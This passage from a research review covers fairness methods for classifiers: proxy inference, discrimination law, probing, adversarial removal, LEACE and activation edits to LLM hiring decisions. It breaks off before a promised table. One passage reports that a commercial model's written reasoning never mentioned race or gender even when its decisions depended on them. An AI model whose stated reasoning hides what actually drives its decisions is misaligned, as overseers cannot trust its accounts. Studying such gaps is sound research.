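Developers often assume that a classifier complies with the 1991 rule against separate cut-off scores if it never receives the protected attribute. Lohaus and colleagues dispute this in three steps:

1. Disparate treatment can rest on an inferred attribute as well as a recorded one. An employer who rejects people because they look female is treating them differently by sex, even if no form states their sex.
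2. The two-headed network exhibits disparate treatment by design, because it infers each person's group and moves the cut-off accordingly.
3. Courts accept evidence of systematic behaviour when they cannot establish directly why somebody made a decision. If a regularised network behaves like the two-headed one, the same conclusion applies to it.

The first step cites *Hunt v. Cromartie*, where the plaintiffs argued that location had served as a proxy for race. The third step relies on a federal appeals court's description of indirect evidence, which includes proof that "similarly situated" employees outside the plaintiff's group systematically received better treatment. Here, two people with the same target score count as similarly situated, and the gender term distinguishes between them.

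The last step is the easiest to attack, because anyone can subtract an arbitrary amount from a classifier's score for one gender and call the remainder the "unbiased" score. Splitting a score into two parts can therefore prove discrimination only if the remainder measures something that makes people comparable. If the remainder comes from a model trained on prejudiced ratings by past managers, two people with the same score may not be equally good candidates, and an employer could argue that the correction only repairs a faulty measurement. Lohaus and colleagues accept this defence but expect it to succeed only in narrow circumstances. It could be raised against their own clearest example, since "attractive" is a subjective label.

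Intent is another difficulty. Joshua Kroll and colleagues thought it safest for developers to build non-discrimination into an algorithm from the start, and expected courts to object more to changing people's scores afterwards. The legal scholar Jason Bent argued instead that using racial data with a fairness constraint shows an intention to treat races differently, even if the data are used only in training. Lohaus and colleagues take a position between these two. They would judge each system by its behaviour, and they suspect that many criteria based on error rates would survive a legal challenge.

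An individual also cannot easily prove harm. Retraining alone changes about 7% of answers, so a rejected woman cannot use evidence about the system as a whole to show that her inferred gender caused her rejection.

Replacing the regulariser with a method that hides group membership may not solve the legal problem. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that such methods can themselves require disparate treatment. If a disease looks different in men and women, a network must treat similar patients differently to give both groups the same distribution of representations.

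The answer may also vary by attribute. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) notes that courts apply different levels of scrutiny to race, gender and sexual orientation, so it may be lawful for an algorithm to take account of one but not another. The 1991 rule does not mention age, but "young" was one of the nine traits in the experiment.

### US law in 2026

Since Lohaus and colleagues wrote their paper, the US federal government has become more hostile to corrections that take account of race or sex. On 29 June 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves against discrimination claims by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith. An employer that openly adjusts scores by inferred gender is therefore at greater legal risk.

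The court decisions behind the guidelines, *United Steelworkers v. Weber* and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency*, allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans. Former labour officials quoted by FindLaw point out that the Supreme Court has overturned neither decision.

The officials also dispute the Justice Department's opinion on disparate impact, mainly over its reading of *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about a city that discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because they differed by race. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, and that an employer may take such a step only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the officials say that the department relied on a separate opinion that no other justice joined and ignored how the majority reconciled the two doctrines.

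*Ricci* matters for fair classifiers because it leaves employers little room to avoid one kind of liability without risking another. Training for parity reduces the risk of a disparate impact claim but, if Lohaus and colleagues are right, increases the risk of a disparate treatment claim. Employers still face both risks. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the statute's disparate impact provisions still protect workers from unfair AI screening. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a disparate impact case is heading to the Supreme Court and could affect employment law.

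Lenders face a related problem with proxies. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) writes that training a model on proxies arguably involves disparate treatment, and that regulators have given no clear threshold for when an input counts as a proxy. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, proposes flagging an input if any range of its values raises the odds of belonging to a group by more than a chosen factor. For example, if half of all applicants are women, but 95% of those within some range are women, the odds rise from 1 to 19, a factor of 19.

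A review of inputs would not show that the face classifiers estimate gender, though, because the network combines thousands of pixels to make the estimate and no single pixel reveals gender. To detect the estimate, a lender or employer would have to examine the network's representation or its decisions.

### Later studies and contrary results

Few researchers have repeated the central experiment, which increases the fairness penalty step by step and measures the result with a probe. Later work mostly extends the two-headed network or studies other methods.

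The closest extension is *OxonFair*, a software toolkit by Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), which uses two merged heads to satisfy many criteria besides demographic parity. On CelebA traits that depend strongly on gender, it reduced the gap in true-positive rates between men and women from 26.4 to 3.9 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 86.7% to 85.8%. A method that trains the network against an adversary that predicts gender left a gap of 25.0 points. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their toolkit performs a form of positive discrimination based on perceived traits, and may therefore be inappropriate for legal or ethical reasons. Their results confirm that inferring gender is an effective way to equalise outcomes, but they do not show that networks trained with other methods infer gender without being designed to.

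Other fairness methods may work differently. Setting a separate cut-off for each group does not change how people rank within their group. But Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) found in *Reranking individuals* that several popular methods do change these rankings, so their effect is more than a simple shift by gender.

In two-dimensional plots published by Lohaus and colleagues, fairness training pulled men and women apart. *Debiasify* (2024) presents a method that reduces bias without using group labels and appears to have the opposite effect. Its plot of a network trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs shows men and women more mixed together than in an ordinary network. This is weaker evidence than the probe results, because such plots compress hundreds or thousands of numbers into two and can hide a difference that a probe would find. The method also has a different goal,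 better accuracy for the worst-served group, which makes tracking gender less useful.

*Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025), a study of attacks on fair models, also reports the opposite result on CelebA, as explained in a later section.

Results from medical imaging also seem at first to contradict the face experiments. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), models whose representations revealed more about patients' age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps between groups, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), Askari and Golnari removed the demographic information that a linear probe could read from chest X-ray models. Afterwards, the rate at which the models called sick patients healthy differed less between age groups.

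These findings are compatible with those of Lohaus and colleagues if networks can use group information both to produce gaps between groups and to close them. Askari and Golnari's classifiers had no fairness penalty, and such a classifier may use a patient's age as a shortcut that produces a gap, while one trained to equalise selection rates may use the same kind of information to close a gap. We can therefore tell little about whether a model is fair from how much group information its representation contains.

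### Other criteria, other data and larger models

Lohaus and colleagues tested only demographic parity. Equalised odds may create less pressure to infer groups in large image networks, for a reason that Delaney and colleagues describe. These networks often classify every training example correctly, so their training error rate is zero for every group. A penalty on differences in error rates is then also zero and has no effect on training, even if the error rates differ on new photographs. A penalty on differences in selection rates would still be above zero if the groups' true rates differed.

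Gender is also unusually easy to infer from faces. A CV or a short message gives fewer clues, so the most accurate fair rule relies less on its estimate of a person's group. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how large the effect would be for the job applicants and borrowers whom discrimination law mainly concerns.

The probes covered only the last layer. Lohaus and colleagues did not expect their results to hold for the last layer of networks trained with fair representation learning, which removes group information from that layer. They left open whether such networks still use the information in earlier layers.

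Finally, the networks were small by current standards. MobileNetV3-Small has 2.8 million parameters, and ResNet50 has about ten times as many. Newer image models often start from general-purpose representations in which gender is already easy to detect. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025), a linear probe on one such model identified gender in FairFace photographs with about 95% accuracy before any debiasing. For the chest X-ray classifiers that Parikh and colleagues trained without a fairness method, a probe for sex scored 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fairness training can hardly raise scores this high, so researchers will learn more about whether it changes these models by altering the group information inside them and checking how their decisions respond.

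## Text classifiers trained on debiased data

In the face experiments, a penalty for unequal selection rates made gender easier to read from a model. In most text experiments, researchers instead changed the training data or the weight of each example. Compared with ordinary training, some of these changes made gender easier to read from the classifier, and others made it harder.

### Shortcuts in wording

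An early sign that debiasing can make information easier to read came from research on biases involving wording rather than social groups. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained the language model BERT to judge whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Models often learn shortcuts for this task, such as answering "follows" if the first sentence contains every word of the second, or "contradicts" if the second contains a word such as "nobody".

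To discourage a shortcut, a developer can train a weak model that relies on it, then give less weight to the examples that the weak model gets right. In one version, the weight of each example is:

weight = (1 − p)^γ

Here p is the probability that the weak model assigns to the correct answer. With γ = 1, an example with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, and one with p = 0.2 has a weight of 0.8. With γ = 2, the weights are 0.01 and 0.64, so training concentrates even more on examples where the shortcut fails.

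Mendelson and Belinkov compared several such methods with ordinary fine-tuning, which is the further training of a pretrained model for one task. They used description-length probing to measure how easily a linear probe could detect each shortcut. They also tested the models on sentence pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. These are the results for the word-overlap shortcut on a collection of about 430,000 sentence pairs:

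| Model | Compression | Correct answers where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | no data |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 39% |
| Eight debiased models | 3.6 to 4.9 | 53% to 75% |

All eight debiased models relied less on the shortcut, but a probe could detect it more easily in each of them. In six of the seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, models that resisted the shortcut better tended to have higher compression, meaning that the probe could extract the shortcut more easily. Raising γ from 1 to 4 also raised compression. On a second dataset, however, two debiased models resisted the overlap shortcut better than the ordinary model but had lower compression.

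Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) obtained similar results in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*. Three debiasing methods raised compression for word overlap from 3.29 to between 3.68 and 4.34. In their view, these methods change how the model's answer depends on the shortcut, but not whether the model encodes it. They then trained a model to give similar representations to sentence pairs that have the same answer but different shortcuts, and dissimilar ones to pairs that share a shortcut but have different answers. Compression fell to 2.79. This model also scored 68.3% on a test designed to defeat the shortcut, slightly above the other methods (64.9% to 67.3%), so a model can resist a shortcut without making it easier to extract from its representations.

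### Gender in professional biographies

Mendelson and Belinkov warned that the same thing might happen with social bias, but did not test this. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested it for gender in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They used Bias in Bios, a set of almost 400,000 online biographies labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with about 120 million parameters, to predict the occupation. Only 15% of the software engineers in the data are women, so a model can learn to use gender as a clue to occupation.

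The researchers compared ordinary training with three changes to the training data:

- **Subsampling** removes biographies of the more common gender in each occupation until men and women are equally numerous.
- **Oversampling** reaches the same balance by repeating biographies of the less common gender.
- **Scrubbing** deletes first names and gendered words such as "she", "husband" and "Mr".

They trained ten models on each version of the data. To measure bias, they compared the shares of men and women in each occupation whom the model classified correctly. Dividing their totals by the 28 occupations gives the average gap:

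| Training data | Gender compression | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (RoBERTa before fine-tuning) | 10.12 | no data |
| Unchanged | 4.12 | 8.5 |
| Oversampling | 8.52 | 7.7 |
| Subsampling | 3.57 | 5.7 |
| Scrubbing | 1.70 | 7.2 |

Fine-tuning RoBERTa on oversampled data produced twice the compression of ordinary fine-tuning, but less than the model had before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning discards much of the gender information in the pretrained model. Oversampling preserved more of it and need not have created any. The similar effect in the face classifiers may have the same explanation, since they also started from pretrained networks.

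Subsampling reduced the gap most but had no statistically significant effect on compression. Scrubbing affected compression most but reduced the gap only slightly.

Scrubbing also left many clues to gender. A probe still identified gender correctly 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.7% without scrubbing. Words such as "children" and "families" pointed to women, while "software" and "sports" pointed to men. Even among nurses, "midwife" was more typical of women's biographies and "emergency" of men's.

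Part of the drop in probe accuracy may have come from a difference in the input. Orgad and colleagues describe the 90.7% as the result "on the original, non-scrubbed data", which suggests that the other figure comes from scrubbed biographies. If so, the comparison does not show how much less gender information the model would retain from a complete biography.

### Retraining the last layer

A classifier can produce fairer results because its representation contains less gender information, or because its last layer uses that information less. To distinguish between these explanations, Orgad and colleagues froze each fine-tuned model except its last layer, which they retrained on the original, unbalanced biographies. They also measured the correlation between the gap between women and men in each occupation and the share of women in that occupation. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's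 advantage for women rose exactly in line with that share.

| Original training data | Average gap after retraining (percentage points) | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.9 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampling | 9.3 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampling | 7.7 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbing | 7.1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

After subsampling, much of the bias came back. The average gap rose from 5.7 to 7.7 points, and the correlation more than doubled. After scrubbing, both figures barely changed. Orgad and colleagues call it "superficial debiasing" when a model's outputs become fairer but its representation still contains the information needed to restore the bias. This matters if a developer trains a new last layer for another task on a model that somebody else has debiased, and less if the model keeps its original last layer.

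In another experiment, the researchers left the pretrained RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a last layer on top of it. Subsampling cut the average gap from 11.0 to 5.8 points, and accuracy rose slightly, from 82.4% to 83.1%. Gender compression was 10.12 in both cases because the representation had not changed. Training only the last layer can therefore make a classifier treat men and women much more equally while their gender remains very easy to read from the representation.

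The researchers recommend compression as a warning sign of superficial debiasing. Models with higher compression had larger average gaps after retraining. Scrubbing was lowest on both measures, followed by subsampling, ordinary training and oversampling. However, compression did not predict how much bias would return. The gap grew more after subsampling (2.0 points) than after oversampling (1.6 points), even though subsampling had less than half the compression.

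Subsampling shrank the gap but left compression about the same. That combination was the warning, and a developer who looked only for an increase in compression would have missed it.

Across all the RoBERTa models, compression explained 5% of the variation in the total gap before retraining and 45% after it. With DeBERTa, a similar language model, the figures were 0% and 20%. After retraining, compression explained only 5% of the variation in the gap in false-positive rates. The subsampled models had the smallest gap in false-positive rates before retraining and the largest afterwards.

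### Pronouns and gender-swapped examples

Orgad and colleagues also studied coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. In "The surgeon called the nurse because she needed help", a biased model may link "she" to the nurse because it associates nursing with women.

One change anonymised the training data by removing names. Another was gender-swapping, also called counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each example with the genders reversed. In this experiment, the researchers replaced male words with female ones. They measured bias by how much better the model scored on sentences that match occupational stereotypes than on those that contradict them.

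| Training data | Gender compression | Score difference before retraining | Score difference after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.98 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Names anonymised | 2.07 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Gender-swapped examples added | 1.50 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Both changes | 1.54 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Gender-swapping reduced both compression and bias, and most of the improvement remained after retraining. Anonymising names raised compression slightly and did not reduce bias. Compression predicted the score difference much better here than in the biographies, explaining 82% of its variation before retraining and 71% after.

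In this experiment, however, the researchers hid the pronouns and trained the probe to predict whether an occupation, such as nurse, is stereotypically male or female. The results therefore show how strongly the model associates occupations with gender, not how well it infers a particular person's gender. Fine-tuning also had the opposite effect, raising compression from 0.96 to 1.98, probably because gender helps determine whom a pronoun refers to but is little use for predicting an occupation once the rest of a biography is known.

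### Gender in general-purpose text models

Developers can also try to reduce bias before they fine-tune a model for a task. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) studied encoders, models such as BERT that turn text into representations for search engines and classifiers. They probed every layer for the gender of the people in the same set of biographies. In all the encoders, gender was easiest to read from the last layer.

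They then tested several debiasing methods. Besides gender-swapping, they tried a higher rate of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it relies less on any single pattern. These are the compression figures they report for the last layer:

| Model | Method | Gender compression |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | None | 23.08 |
| BERT-large | Gender-swapping during pretraining | 11.98 |
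| BERT-large | Gender-swapping after pretraining | 20.34 |
| BERT-base | None | 23.47 |
| BERT-base | More dropout after pretraining | 24.63 |

Gender-swapping during pretraining halved compression, but gender-swapping after pretraining had only a small effect. More dropout during pretraining also lowered compression, though by less. ADELE, which trains small added modules on gender-swapped text, gave mixed results. The researchers judged a method that projects gender out of the representation to be ineffective. The next section describes other erasure methods, which work differently.

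The increase for BERT-base is weak evidence that dropout makes gender easier to read, because in Orgad and colleagues' experiments, compression often varied by more than that between models trained in the same way. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar draw inconsistent conclusions. They describe most of the methods as ineffective but write that all of them reduced gender encoding to some extent.

More dropout improved BERT-base's results on all three tests of biased output. This is another case where a model's outputs became less biased without any reduction in the gender information inside it. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a study of small language models, likewise found that gender-swapping reduced measured bias and that dropout had a weaker effect. It did not measure how easily a probe could read gender.

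Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also fine-tuned three encoders to predict occupations without debiasing. Gender compression fell sharply in all three, as it had for RoBERTa. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that much of the bias in fine-tuned models comes from the final classifier, so changing the pretrained encoder may do little to make the fine-tuned model's decisions fairer.

### Why the methods differ

No experiment has isolated the reasons for these differences, but the incentives that each method creates suggest some.

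Gender-swapping gives a model two versions of the same text with the same correct answer. Any effect of the swapped words on its prediction adds to the error, so training rewards the model for ignoring them. Other clues to gender can remain in the text. In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) fine-tuned BERT on gender-swapped biographies. Afterwards, changing the gendered words had almost no effect on the predicted occupation. But the gap in accuracy between real biographies of men and women hardly shrank, presumably because they differ in more than their gendered words.

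Subsampling gives each occupation equal numbers of men and women, so gender no longer directly helps the model predict occupation. Training then gives the model no incentive to favour either gender, but it doesn't strongly push the model to remove gender from its representation either. A fairness regulariser, by contrast, leaves the imbalance in the data and rewards the model for offsetting it, which the model can do by estimating each person's group. This may be why the regulariser made gender easier to read from face classifiers, while subsampling did not do so in text classifiers.

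Subsampling is impractical when one group is rare. According to *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the Bias in Bios training set contains biographies of 973 female and 173 male paralegals. Balancing them by subsampling would leave 346 of the 1,146 biographies. The researchers needed 1,100 examples for each occupation, so they created more by changing the gender in existing biographies.

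Oversampling avoids discarding data by repeating examples. If 15% of software engineers are women, each woman's biography must appear between five and six times on average to match the number of men's biographies. Orgad and colleagues suggest that this repetition may encourage the model to learn correlations between gender and occupation. Alternatively, the model may memorise the repeated biographies. Once it classified them correctly, further training would change the pretrained representation little, and the gender information in it would survive.

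Two results fit the memorisation explanation. Oversampling cut the average gap from 11.0 to 5.5 points when the researchers trained only the last layer, which can memorise much less than the full network, but only from 8.5 to 7.7 when they trained the full network. Chen and colleagues also found that oversampling reduced bias less than subsampling or reweighting did when they fine-tuned full models. A more direct test would be to balance the data with new biographies of women instead of copies and check whether compression still rises.

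The methods for countering wording shortcuts seem closer to the fairness regulariser. They give extra weight to examples where the shortcut fails, but the model must still answer the other examples correctly. It may do this best by detecting the shortcut and correcting for it. Word overlap is also genuine evidence of how two sentences are related, so representing it can help a model judge that relation.

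In text classifiers, even methods that resemble the regulariser do not always make group membership easier to infer. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, trained small networks on top of frozen language models. One method changed how often training sampled each group to reduce the gap in the model's predictions. Another adjusted the training objective according to each group's prediction error. On biographies, a probe for gender was already 98% accurate without debiasing, which left almost no room for an increase.

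Shen and colleagues' second dataset consisted of tweets labelled as African American English or Standard American English, which a model had to classify as happy or sad. Without debiasing, a probe identified the dialect 87.9% of the time, leaving more room for an increase than in the first dataset, and true-positive rates differed between the dialects by about 39 percentage points. Resampling cut the difference to about 9 points, with a probe accuracy of 88.4%. Adjusting the objective cut it to about 10 points, with a probe accuracy of 85.7%. Neither method made the dialect clearly easier for the probe to identify. But both methods aimed at equal true-positive rates, not equal selection rates, and Shen and colleagues did not gradually vary the strength of a penalty, as Lohaus and colleagues did with faces.

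## Methods that remove group information from a model

The penalties and data changes in the last two sections do not prevent a model from representing people's groups. Other methods try to remove that information from the model's representations, either during training or by editing them afterwards.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training sets two networks against each other. An encoder turns each input, such as a tweet, into a representation. A classifier uses the representation for the intended task, and another network, the adversary, uses it to predict the protected attribute. Training repeats two adjustments:

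1. The adversary changes its weights to predict the attribute better.
2. The encoder and the classifier change theirs to reduce this quantity:

task error − λ × adversary's error

Because of the minus sign, the encoder is trained to make the adversary fail, and a higher λ gives this goal more weight. In practice, the encoder and the adversary are updated at the same time. A layer between them reverses the adversary's training signal before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes the adversary worse.

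If the adversary can only guess a person's group, the group information appears to be gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained encoders on tweets for two tasks, predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative and predicting whether it mentioned another user. The groups were balanced so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then froze each encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, to predict group membership. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and was trained on the same tweets.

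| Task and protected attribute | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary and adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The adversary's accuracy was around 50% in every case, but the attacker always did better. For sentiment and race, its accuracy rose to 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

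A likely reason is that the adversary trains against an encoder that changes at every step, whereas the attacker trains on a fixed one. The adversary's accuracy may therefore be 50% only because the encoder changed too fast for it. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once. Each helped somewhat, but none removed the information completely, and the encoder no longer learned its main task when λ was above 5.

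### Deleting a gender direction

A developer can also edit a finished representation. Early work did this with word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "she" from the list for "he" gives a direction that roughly corresponds to gender. If u is this direction, scaled to length 1, the following edit deletes it from a word's list x:

x′ = x − (u · x)u

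The product u · x measures how far the word lies towards "he" or "she". The edit sets it to zero, so "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that most of the gender information survives this edit. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations, excluding words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the words' original associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. The classifier was even more accurate, at 96.5%, on embeddings from a method that tries to confine gender to a single number during training.

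Deleting one direction barely changes which words are near each other. "Nurse" moves away from "she" but stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A model that screens CVs could therefore still learn to prefer words associated with men.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the deletion with a new linear probe each time, until probes do no better than guessing. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used it to test whether BERT relied on parts of speech.

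Each round may also delete useful information. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) repeated that experiment with 18 parts of speech. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representation, and a probe could still predict the part of speech better than chance. The paper's own method removed only 17 dimensions. INLP had its largest effect on BERT at layer 6 and the new method at layer 11, so researchers who relied on INLP may have focused on the wrong part of the network.

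### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues' method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), is based on the fact that a linear probe can detect group membership if and only if the groups' average representations differ.

A linear probe only multiplies and adds, so its average raw score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation. If women and men have the same average representation, every linear probe gives them the same average score and, by the usual measures of error, predicts gender no better than a probe that gives everybody the same answer. If the averages differ at all, some linear probe can use the difference to do better.

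LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − average of x)

W rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that differs between the groups on average, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE then subtracts the result from x.

With two groups, the formula simplifies to:

x′ = x − g(x) × (women's average − men's average)

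The eraser contains a linear gender predictor, g(x), scaled so that its average is one unit higher for women than for men.

Suppose a representation has two numbers, years of experience and a number that tracks gender. Women average (4, 1) and men average (6, −1), so the women's average minus the men's is (−2, 2). If the groups are equally large and g depends almost entirely on the gender number, g is about 0.5 for a typical woman and −0.5 for a typical man, and the edit moves both to about (5, 0). But it also moves a woman with 8 years of experience from (8, 1) to (9, 0), and a man with 8 years from (8, −1) to (7, 0). The edit hides gender by estimating it and adjusting each person's experience according to the estimate, much as the two-headed face classifier adjusted its scores.

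He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some such adjustment is unavoidable when the attribute is related to the task. In the first section's example, 60% of women and 20% of men were qualified. Suppose a linear score gives qualified people, on average, one point more than unqualified people of the same gender. Women as a group then average 0.6 points more than unqualified women, and men as a group average 0.2 points more than unqualified men. After LEACE, women and men must have the same average score, so men must score 0.4 points more, on average, than equally qualified women. This is the same conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds, and an example of what Parikh and colleagues argued about methods that hide group membership.

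Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's representations of the biographies described earlier. The typical gap between women's and men's true-positive rates fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the profession classifier to the erased representations, accuracy recovered slightly, to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 15.8 points. LEACE equalises average scores, which does not guarantee equal true-positive rates.

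### What non-linear probes still find

Two groups can have the same average representation and still differ greatly. If one number in a representation is always 0 for men and is −1 or 1 equally often for women, both groups average 0 and a linear probe fails. A probe that checks whether the number is 0 identifies everyone's group correctly.

He and colleagues applied LEACE to representations of CelebA faces from four image models, using 85 pairs of traits. They scored probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the faces used to fit LEACE and about 0.54 to 0.55 on new faces, but a non-linear probe scored 0.86 to 0.90 on the new faces. A developer who checked only with linear probes would have wrongly concluded that the traits were hidden.

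Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, developed a stronger method called FaRM. It trains a network to make the representations of people in the same group as different from each other as possible, so that group members no longer resemble one another. They compared it with INLP on BERT's representations of biographies, using non-linear probes:

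| Representation | Gender identified correctly | Profession identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.6% | 80.9% |
| After INLP | 94.9% | 77.8% |
| After FaRM | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| Always guessing the commonest answer | 53.9% | about 29% |

FaRM hid gender almost completely but lost much of the information about professions, probably because the two are closely related in these data.

When the researchers trained FaRM for a particular task, it kept more of the information useful for that task. On tweets, a probe for the author's dialect did almost no better than always giving the same answer, while the score for predicting sentiment fell only from 76.9 to 73.2. But the share of tweets classified as happy still differed between the two dialects by 13 percentage points, compared with 15 without FaRM, so the representation must still have contained some dialect information that the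 probe did not detect.

If the only later step is linear, it can't use the leftover information to give the groups different average scores. But if more layers follow, or the developer shares the representation, a non-linear calculation may recover the group. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can block every non-linear probe without damaging the representation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose.

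### Karvonen and Marks on hiring prompts

Most erasure methods assume a single representation of each text, but chat models have one for every word at every layer. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) adapted erasure to chat models that screen CVs.

One test used 111 real CVs of IT workers, with the names changed to suggest that the candidate was Black or White and male or female. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder of discrimination law. With simple prompts, the four open models tested invited Black and White candidates to interview at nearly the same rate.

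The gaps grew when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Three leading commercial models at the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when given a description of Meta. Across all the tests, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points, and the models consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

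Asking the commercial models to reason before answering closed the gap, but it reopened when the prompt also required them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and found no mention of race or gender in its written reasoning.

The models also reacted to college affiliation alone. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the CVs and added one line about membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black colleges, while Georgetown and Emory are mostly White. The open models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges, by at most 7.6 points. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal prestige or location as well as race. Their best evidence that race was involved comes from editing the models.

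To find a race direction, they ran texts about hypothetical Black and White people through each model and averaged the representations for each group. The difference between the averages, rescaled and set to length 1, is the direction u. They did the same for gender. For each direction, they calculated the midpoint between the groups:

b = ½ × (u · average of group 1 + u · average of group 2)

While the model reads a CV, the edit moves every representation v to that midpoint:

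v′ = v − (u · v − b)u

Suppose the two groups average 3 and −1 along the race direction, so the midpoint is 1. A representation at 2.4 is 1.4 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 1.4 times u. Every candidate then has a value of 1 along that direction, whatever their name or college suggests. The edit applies to race and gender together, at every word and every layer.

Deleting the direction would set everyone's value along it to 0, which may be far from any value the model normally computes. In early trials, deletion left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

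Moving to the midpoint typically cut the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also reduced the gaps when college affiliation signalled race, even though the researchers had derived the race direction from separate texts that signalled race in other ways. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the colleges and that their decisions depended on it.

The cost in general ability was small for most models. Karvonen and Marks measured it with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects:

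| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Where the models had shown no bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. The tests omitted some features of real hiring, such as detailed job descriptions. The edit also requires access to a model's internals, so an employer who uses a commercial model over the internet can't apply it.

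### A race subspace that transferred poorly

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reports less encouraging results for two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. Nguyen and Tan invented profiles of university and job applicants with names that suggested a race. Gemma favoured White and Asian applicants, unlike the models that Karvonen and Marks tested. Its measured bias in hiring more than doubled when they told it not to discriminate, and several other instructions made it reject everyone.

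Nguyen and Tan then searched for a race subspace, a set of directions that together represent race. They ran the model on two applicants and copied its activations in the candidate subspace from one run into the other. They adjusted the subspace to make the model's decision match the one it would have made with the applicants' names swapped. For Gemma, the decisions matched in up to 85% of cases. The subspace had 500 dimensions out of 2,048, so it probably contained more than race.

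To reduce bias, they gave every applicant the same average values within the subspace, or deleted it. These are Gemma's admission rates:

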